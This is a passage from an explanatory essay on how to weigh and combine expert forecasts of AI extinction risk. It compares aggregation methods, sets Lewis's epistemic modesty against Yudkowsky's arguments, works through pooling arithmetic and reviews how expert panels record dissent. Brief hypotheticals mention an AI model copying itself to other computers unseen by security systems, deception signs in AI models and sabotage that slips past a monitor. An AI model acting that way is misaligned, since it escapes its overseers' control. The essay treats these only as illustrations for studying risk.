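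If the evidence misleads everybody, Prelec and colleagues accept that the method returns the answer that best fits that evidence, which may be false. They suggest putting the qualification into the question, for example by asking whether a certain amount of warming is more likely than not "given current evidence". A question about AI risk could use the same wording. But if researchers can learn nothing from today's models about how a superintelligence would behave, no way of counting their opinions can provide that information.

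### Hidden experts and what they can say about each other

Most people who think about AI risk think in probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. Wilkening and colleagues (2022) adapted the surprisingly popular method to probabilities to find "hidden experts in the crowd", and *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) classes their version as a successor to the original. Each person states a probability and predicts the group's average probability. If the actual average is higher than the average prediction, the method chooses yes. In the invented Philadelphia question above, the average probability of yes is 50% and the average prediction is 57%, so the method correctly chooses no. In theory, this version always gives more influence to people with better evidence, which the original doesn't. It also did better than the original on 500 problems.

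For a future event, the method's yes or no can't be taken literally. Suppose researchers' average probability of extinction is 18%, but they had predicted an average of 12%. If the method's assumptions held, the gap would suggest that the group as a whole has more reason for worry than its average shows, and that 18% is too low. It would not show that extinction is coming.

Asking experts about each other can also separate what they all know from what each knows alone. An earlier result showed that, in the worst case, no formula for combining experts' forecasts does better than following one expert chosen at random. In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) address this by asking the experts further questions.

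Suppose a quantity is the sum of six numbers, each as likely to be positive as negative. Five experts all know one of the numbers, 4, and each also knows a different one of the other five, which are 1, −2, 3, 0 and −1. The true total is 5. Each expert estimates it by adding the two numbers they know, so the estimates are 5, 2, 7, 4 and 3. An analyst who sees only these estimates can't tell how much of each is shared. But if the analyst asks the first expert to predict the second expert's estimate, the answer will be 4, because the first expert knows the shared number and has no reason to expect the second expert's private number to be above or below zero. The analyst can then subtract 4 from each estimate, add up the remainders to get 1, and add the shared 4 back once to get the true total of 5.

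With AI risk, the shared number might correspond to an argument that everyone has read on LessWrong, and the private numbers to what each person has seen in their own work. A novice who tries to discount a community's agreement has to guess how much of it comes from common reading. This method would measure that by asking members what they expect other members to say.

The number of questions needed grows with the number of experts. With *n* experts and *d* questions, the best guarantee leaves a share of the avoidable error equal to

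$$1-\frac{d}{n}$$

Three questions to a group of ten would leave 70% in the worst case, and ten questions could remove all of it. The theory assumes that every expert knows how information is spread across the group. It also relies on paying experts for accuracy. One expert's answer can be scored against another's, but the last payment in the chain must depend on the real outcome, so the theory's guarantee of honest answers doesn't cover extinction.

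#### Limits that no formula can remove

Suppose two experts each see a different one of two tossed coins, and an event happens exactly when the coins match. Each correctly says 50%. Together they know whether the event will happen, but nobody could work it out from their two forecasts. Chen and colleagues show that because such cases are possible, an analyst who doesn't know how the experts' information is related can't do better in the worst case than ignoring both forecasts and always saying 50%. If the experts' evidence is independent once the underlying facts are fixed, the worst-case loss falls to about a tenth of that.

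Knowledge about AI risk could be split between people, as with the two coins. One researcher might know that a model can copy itself to other computers, and another might know that a common security system fails to notice such copying. Each could reasonably report a low risk. They would discover the danger only by talking to each other, and no formula could derive it from their separate estimates. By talking, people could also discover that two worries cancel each other out.

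Chen and colleagues also describe a case in which an analyst can identify the better-informed of two experts without knowing the correct answers. If both experts are calibrated, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the one whose forecasts spread more widely is better informed. For example, a calibrated weather forecaster who often says 5% or 95% knows more than one who always says 50%. This rule is easy to misapply to AI risk, because anyone who used it without checking calibration would conclude that the best-informed people are Yampolskiy, at 99.9%, and Prakash Narayanan, at zero.

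*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) shows how combining the predictions of calibrated experts can reveal risks that none of them knew. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient. One doctor can't tell types 1 and 2 apart and gives both a 30% risk of a disease. Another recognises type 1, gives it 10%, and can't tell types 2 and 3 apart. If both doctors are calibrated, types 1 and 2 must average 30%, so type 2's risk is 50%, which neither doctor knew. Developers could use the method to combine reviewers who each recognise different signs of deception in AI models. But it needs many similar cases and a record of what each expert says about each type, and the first superintelligence will be a single case.

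### Which dissenters each method would find

| Method | Minority knowledge it can recover | Minority knowledge it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classical model | A few people who judge their own uncertainty well on many similar questions | A correct insight about one unprecedented event; an insight from someone who is otherwise overconfident |
| Surprisingly popular answer | A fact that a few people know, when they also know why others get it wrong | Knowledge that people expect to be even more widespread than it is |
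| Hidden-expert version | Better evidence that shows in a few people's probabilities | The same, and any case where people misjudge the group's average |
| Predicting each other's estimates | Private evidence hidden behind a large amount of shared reading | Evidence that matters only in combination with somebody else's |
| Building a new expert | Distinctions that each expert makes on part of the cases | Anything about a case with no precedent |

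Yudkowsky's claim to be right doesn't fit any row well. He claims to have followed an argument correctly where most people went wrong, not to know a fact that others could look up, like the name of a state capital. If he is right, people who understand the argument might be able to predict exactly where others will stop following it, which would make their predictions of the vote unusually accurate. But people who are sure of a bad argument can also be good at predicting that others will reject it. The same is true of LeCun, who claims to see through an argument that misleads many of his colleagues.

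None of the experiments described here dealt with AI risk. The XPT's measure of intersubjective accuracy is the closest to a trial, but it ranked people rather than answers. LEAP's question about how panellists will describe AI progress in 2030 isn't one either, because the votes will come years after the predictions and any difference between them could be due to events in between.

AI Impacts could run a first trial by adding just one question to its next survey, asking respondents what percentage of the others will put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. In the latest survey, 51% did. If respondents had expected 35%, "at least 10%" would be the surprisingly popular answer, and if they had expected 60%, it would be "less than 10%". Because so many people answer exactly 10%, the survey should also ask about thresholds such as 7% and 15%.

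Nobody should trust the result until the method has worked on questions about AI whose answers can be checked. To test it, researchers would ask several hundred people yes-or-no questions due to resolve within a year, and for each question collect a vote, a probability and a prediction of how the group will vote. The list of questions would have to be long because, in simulations by Prelec and colleagues, the majority was already right 86% of the time, and a study with 50 questions and 30 people showed a significant advantage for the surprisingly popular answer only 40% of the time. The list would also need to include questions the majority is likely to get wrong, which are hard to choose without already knowing who is right.

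The organisers would also have to discourage manipulation, because campaigners could make their own answer look surprisingly popular by predicting that almost nobody will choose it. Prelec and colleagues recommend the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions of the vote as well as answers that turn out more common than predicted. A campaigner who gave a falsely low prediction would lose points. This penalty might deter someone who wants a prize, but perhaps not someone who believes humanity's survival depends on the result.

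## How much weight to give a dissenter

Nobody has yet tried these formulas on AI risk, so a reader who hears from a dissenter still has to decide how much to change their own estimate. Suppose most researchers put the risk at 5%, and someone who has studied the subject for twenty years says 95%. The reader could stay close to 5%, because the dissenter is one person among many, or examine the dissenter's arguments and side with them if the arguments seem sound. Two writers defended these answers within weeks of each other in 2017.

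### The case for modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) argues for a strong version of the first answer. Lewis uses *epistemic modesty* to mean that your belief about almost anything should follow the weighted opinion of everyone at least as well placed to judge it as you are, with your own opinion counted once, like anybody else's.

Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, have seen the same tree, and have heard all of each other's reasons. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, because nothing favours one of them over the other. Lewis argues that Adam should say 60% too, since being Adam is no evidence that Adam is right. Adam's 80% already reflects any good reasons he has for his view, so giving them extra weight would count them twice.

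Averaging also cancels out mistakes. If people's errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates typically has a tenth the error of a single estimate. People who know more should get more weight. Lewis compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns almost nothing from the sundial.

People who reject a mainstream view often say that the experts are biased. Lewis replies, "How are you better?" If a layperson shows that salaries distort AI researchers' judgement, that is a reason to trust the researchers less, but not a reason to trust the layperson more. Lewis advises anyone with a new argument to show it to the experts. If they read it and hardly change their minds, it was probably weaker than it seemed. In his experience, even the best contrarians are like venture capitalists, who do better than chance but are wrong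 most of the time.

Choosing the experts is difficult. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who asks whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Explosives experts would generally have said no, and Manhattan Project physicists would have said yes. On AI, the median estimate of the risk was about 5% among machine-learning researchers in 2023 and 0.38% among the XPT's superforecasters, and MIRI's researchers would give a far higher figure. A modest reader should weight these groups by their reliability, but that requires much of the judgement that modesty was meant to replace. Lewis accepts that strong modesty therefore works less well in contested fields. He also admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject strong modesty, so a modest person should arguably reject it too, but he makes an exception for modesty itself.

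### When a field has reasons to stay wrong

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) replies that some fields are much harder to beat than others, and that an outsider can often see why. Anyone who notices that a share price is wrong can profit by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price, so an amateur shouldn't expect to find such mistakes. But a mistake at the Bank of Japan, which Yudkowsky believed was creating too little money, could last for years, because its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew and nobody else could change the policy.

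In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky explains that he sided with a minority of economists, above all Scott Sumner, rather than working out a better policy himself. He did so after following their arguments and watching whose short-term predictions came true. He compares choosing a side in this way to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it. Japan changed its policy, and Yudkowsky cites the 2.3% growth that followed, but a single growth figure is weak evidence for a theory of money.

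In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects outsiders to outperform a field only rarely. He estimates that a person can substantially improve on existing knowledge zero to two times in a lifetime, after years of work. About once a year, the same person might combine other people's dissenting ideas into something that works better for their own needs, such as a treatment for winter depression. They can take a side in an existing dispute between experts much more often.

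Yudkowsky also describes a mistake of his own. When experiments had ruled out 90% of the possible masses for the Higgs boson, he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find it. The bet made sense only if physicists' theory had deserved odds of less than about 10 to 1 before the search began. Physicists found the particle in the remaining 10%, and he concluded that he had underrated them. He warns that careless critics will find a broken system wherever they look, and that many people who look for correct contrarians end up with faith healers. In *Book review*, a reviewer of the book adds that people who claim to see such failures need decent evidence of their own ability, because voters would probably have fixed any problem whose solution was obvious to the average person.

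By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the mainstream estimate of AI risk could stay wrong for a long time because nobody can make money by correcting it. An investor who correctly bets on extinction can't collect the winnings. But this doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, since AI companies could gain from a low estimate and safety charities from a high one. A novice still has to judge whether a superintelligence would have lethal goals.

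People can test explanations based on incentives. Yudkowsky gives the example of American babies who died of liver damage while the law restricted sales of a safer intravenous food. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy it, which is evidence against the cynical explanation that the parents didn't care. Similarly, if salaries explain why AI researchers give low estimates of the risk, researchers who retire should raise theirs. If donations explain the high estimates, safety researchers who move to unrelated jobs should lower theirs.

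Yudkowsky's more general objection is that modesty ignores evidence. Many people who believe they are awake are dreaming. Someone who considered only that fact would have to put their chance of being asleep at about a third, but a person who is awake has evidence that a dreamer lacks. Yudkowsky argues that people with good evidence of their own reliability should likewise use it, even though cranks claim to have such evidence too. Lewis could accept this when others can check the evidence, because they would then give those people more weight. The two still disagree about evidence that only the dissenter finds convincing.

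### Keeping two figures

A middle position is to keep two estimates. Your *independent impression* is what you would believe if you ignored other people's disagreement, though you may use any of their reasons that you find convincing. Your *all-things-considered belief* takes the disagreement into account, and is the one you act on. For example, Hinton's independent impression is over 50%, and his all-things-considered belief is 10–20%.

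The encyclopedia entry *Independent impression* traces the idea to a 2008 blog discussion in which Yudkowsky suggested the name. Robin Hanson later pointed out that the line between an independent impression and deference is blurred. If you looked something up in an encyclopedia last week, it is unclear whether what you learned counts as your own impression or as deference. Lewis arrived at the same distinction independently, and it answers one of the main complaints about modesty, that a group of modest people would copy each other.

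A comment on Lewis's post illustrates that complaint with people who guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person announces a mixture of their own observation and the average of the earlier guesses:

$$\text{guess} = D\times\text{average so far} + (1-D)\times\text{own observation}$$

The commenter reports from unpublished simulations that the crowd approaches the true weight more slowly as *D*, the amount of deference, rises. This also follows from the formula. If nobody defers, the average of 100 guesses typically has 10% of the error of one observation. If everyone gives the earlier guesses half the weight, it has about 15%, and if they give them 90%, about 66%. A crowd that defers that much learns little more from a hundred people than from two or three. If everyone announced their own observation and deferred only in private, each person could use all hundred observations.

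People may also do better to *act* on their own impressions when they can divide up the work. Suppose one safety researcher in ten thinks an unpopular approach is the most promising. If they all act on the majority's view, nobody will study it. If each acts on their own impression, about a tenth will study it, which may be close to the right share. This works for research but not for a decision that only one government can make.

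In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust considers the opposite question of when people may distrust their own standards for judging. Many philosophers think you must regard your own standards as among the most reliable available to you, since otherwise your beliefs don't fit together. Daoust argues that this need not hold when people with limited abilities work together, as on a jury.

### One who is certain and one whom people ignore

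Paul Ehrlich in 1968 was certain and wrong. Hinton in 2005 was right about neural networks, and most of his field ignored him.

A modest reader in 1968 would have asked plant breeders as well as Ehrlich, and worried about famine without sharing his certainty. In 2005, the same reader would have thought neural networks would probably fail again, and changed their mind only after the 2012 image-recognition contest. Modesty limits how wrong the reader can be, but it makes them slow to come around whenever a dissenter is right.

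Readers could not have told from incentives whether Ehrlich or Hinton was right. Ehrlich's readers could correctly say that no government was responsible for the world's population. Hinton's readers could say that reviewers prefer the methods they use themselves, but Lenat's readers could say the same, and his project, Cyc, failed. Readers had to judge the arguments about harvests and computing power.

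Keeping two estimates would have let Hinton continue his work and argue for it while admitting that he might well be wrong. It would have helped less with Ehrlich. He was certain, so he would have seen no reason to lower his estimate, and his listeners would have had to lower it themselves.

Brier scores show how good a reader's judgement must be before it is worth following. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 dissenters are right, and that a reader who examines their arguments finds 60% of the correct dissenters and 10% of the mistaken ones convincing. The reader then believes 30 correct dissenters and 95 mistaken ones.

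| What the reader does | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Says 5% for every dissenter | 0.048 |
| Says 95% for the convincing ones and 5% for the rest | 0.106 |
| Says 24% for the convincing ones and 2% for the rest | 0.042 |

The reader's judgement is useful because the best possible score depends on it. But a reader who sides outright with every convincing dissenter scores more than twice as badly as one who ignores the arguments. Siding with them would beat a constant estimate of 5% only if fewer than about 3% of the mistaken dissenters were convincing. These numbers are invented, but they support a position between Lewis's and Yudkowsky's. A good argument from a dissenter should often raise a reader's estimate severalfold and still leave it well below 50%.

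### The arithmetic of a one-tenth weight

Suppose the reader decides to give the dissenter a tenth of the weight and the mainstream the rest. (Performance weighting could set that share if the panel had good seed questions.) The reader still needs a formula for *pooling*, or combining, the two probabilities. The simplest is to average them:

$$0.9\times 5\% + 0.1\times 95\% = 14\%$$

The other common method is to average the *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and 95% is odds of 19 to 1. Their natural logarithms are −2.94 and +2.94. The weighted average is

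$$0.9\times(-2.94) + 0.1\times 2.94 = -2.36$$

which is odds of about 0.095 to 1, or a probability of 8.7%. The table also shows the results for a dissenter who puts the risk at 0.1%.

| Weight on the dissenter | Dissenter at 95%: average of probabilities | Dissenter at 95%: average of log-odds | Dissenter at 0.1%: average of probabilities | Dissenter at 0.1%: average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
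| 5% | 9.5% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 14% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 23% | 14.6% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

Raising the alarmed dissenter's weight from 10% to 12% raises the average probability only from 14% to 15.8%. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities lowers it by more than five percentage points, and the reader would have to give the dissenter 19% of the weight to get back to 14%. The choice of formula matters less when the estimates are closer together. In Ngo's calculation about Yudkowsky's claims, which combined 45% with 10%, averaging probabilities gives about 20% and averaging log-odds gives about 17%.

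With a starting estimate of 5%, averaging probabilities gives alarming dissenters much more influence than reassuring ones, because 5% is already close to zero. A dissenter given a tenth of the weight can raise the average by 9.5 percentage points by saying 100%, but can lower it by only half a point by saying zero. Averaging log-odds gives a reassuring dissenter more influence than averaging probabilities does, because a fall from 5% to 0.1% shrinks the odds by a factor of more than 50.

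The right formula depends on what the weight means. If a 10% weight means a 10% chance that the dissenter's whole account of AI is correct, and catastrophe is 95% likely on that account, then averaging probabilities is correct. An alarming dissenter should then move the average more than a reassuring one, because a 10% chance that a lethal theory is true adds a lot of risk, while the same chance of a reassuring theory can remove at most a tenth of it. If both figures are instead rough estimates from the same evidence, with errors that tend to scale the odds up or down, averaging log-odds is usually better.

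The first interpretation can count the dissenter twice. Most AI researchers have heard that AI might kill everyone, and their 5% may already include some chance that the people who say so are right. Suppose a typical researcher gives Yudkowsky's account a 3% chance of being correct and puts the risk at about 2.2% if it is wrong, for a total risk of 5%. A reader who instead gives his account a 10% chance should then put the total risk at 11.5%, not 14%.

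Averaging log-odds has a different weakness, because it gives the most extreme figures too much influence. If Prakash Narayanan's zero gets any weight at all, the result is zero, whatever everyone else thinks. If a dissenter at 99.9% gets a tenth of the weight, the mainstream's 5% rises to 12.4%. With a dissenter at 99.9999%, it rises to 22%, though few people could say what evidence separates 99.9% from 99.9999%. Anyone who uses this method should limit answers to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%, and set the limits before seeing the answers.

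### Belief and attention

A dissenter's argument can deserve time or money even when their probability estimate deserves little weight. Garfinkel made a similar distinction when he praised Yudkowsky's originality but not his estimates. Scott Sumner applies the distinction to himself. Lewis quotes him as saying that he argues for his theory to nudge economists towards the truth, but that if he were dictator he should carry out the policy most economists prefer.

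Suppose an outsider claims that a company's monitoring system misses one type of sabotage by AI agents, and the company thinks there is a 3% chance that the outsider is right. A test would cost £100,000, and failing to find and fix a real flaw would cost £50 million. The test is worth £1.5 million on average, or fifteen times its price, so the company should run it even if it believes the outsider is probably wrong. Similarly, if a sceptic claims that an expensive safeguard does nothing, and there is a small chance that this is true, a cheap test could save the company a lot of money.

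This calculation fails when the possible loss is everyone's life, because almost any warning, even a crank's, would then seem to justify a hearing, and nobody has time for all of them. It is more useful to ask how much a test would cost and whether the result would change anyone's mind. Attention also shouldn't depend on a person's p(doom), because that would reward exaggeration. A person who puts the risk at 3% and proposes an experiment may deserve a grant more than someone who says 99% and proposes none.

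Where no experiment is possible, Lewis suggests a bet. A dissenter and a sceptic choose an expert to read the dissenter's argument for a fee. If the expert's view moves significantly towards the dissenter's, the sceptic pays, and otherwise the dissenter does. On AI risk, the two sides could choose a cryptographer or a virologist who had never taken part in the debate. The bet would measure how persuasive the argument is, not whether it is true, but it would cost little and bring in people with different training. It would also test whether dissenters know how their arguments sound to other people.

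### How expert panels record dissent

Governments mostly get expert opinion on AI through panels, which have to turn many opinions into a single text. The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. More than 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The next draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content and adopted comments "where appropriate".

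People with very different views took part. Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers, and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Garfinkel and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed drafts informally. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or anyone else who worked on it. This lets people who disagree put their names to the same document, but readers can't tell from it who disagreed with what, or how strongly.

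On some uncertain questions, Bengio and colleagues give a range of outcomes. They consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Both *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* fit within that range. But a range without probabilities doesn't show whether one contributor in fifty expects a dramatic acceleration or half of them do, and a government would want to prepare differently in each case.

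The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. The panel's 40 members declare a "broad consensus", but none has to endorse every point. The phrase would fit agreement among 38 members, but it could also fit agreement among 30.

Agreement between the two documents is also weaker evidence than it seems. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the panel he chairs. Both documents use the term "evidence dilemma" for having to act before the facts are clear.

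Panels could record dissent more precisely with little extra work. Before reading a draft, each member could privately write down a probability for each of a few defined outcomes, and the panel could publish all the answers without names. Members far from the median could add a paragraph on their reasons and on what evidence would change their minds. The Bank of England already goes further by publishing how each member of its interest-rate committee voted. Later readers could then see how small the minority was and, once the outcomes were known, whether the outliers had been right.

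Even a complete record would cover only the people on the panel. Neither Yudkowsky nor LeCun is among the named writers, senior advisers or informal reviewers of Bengio's report.
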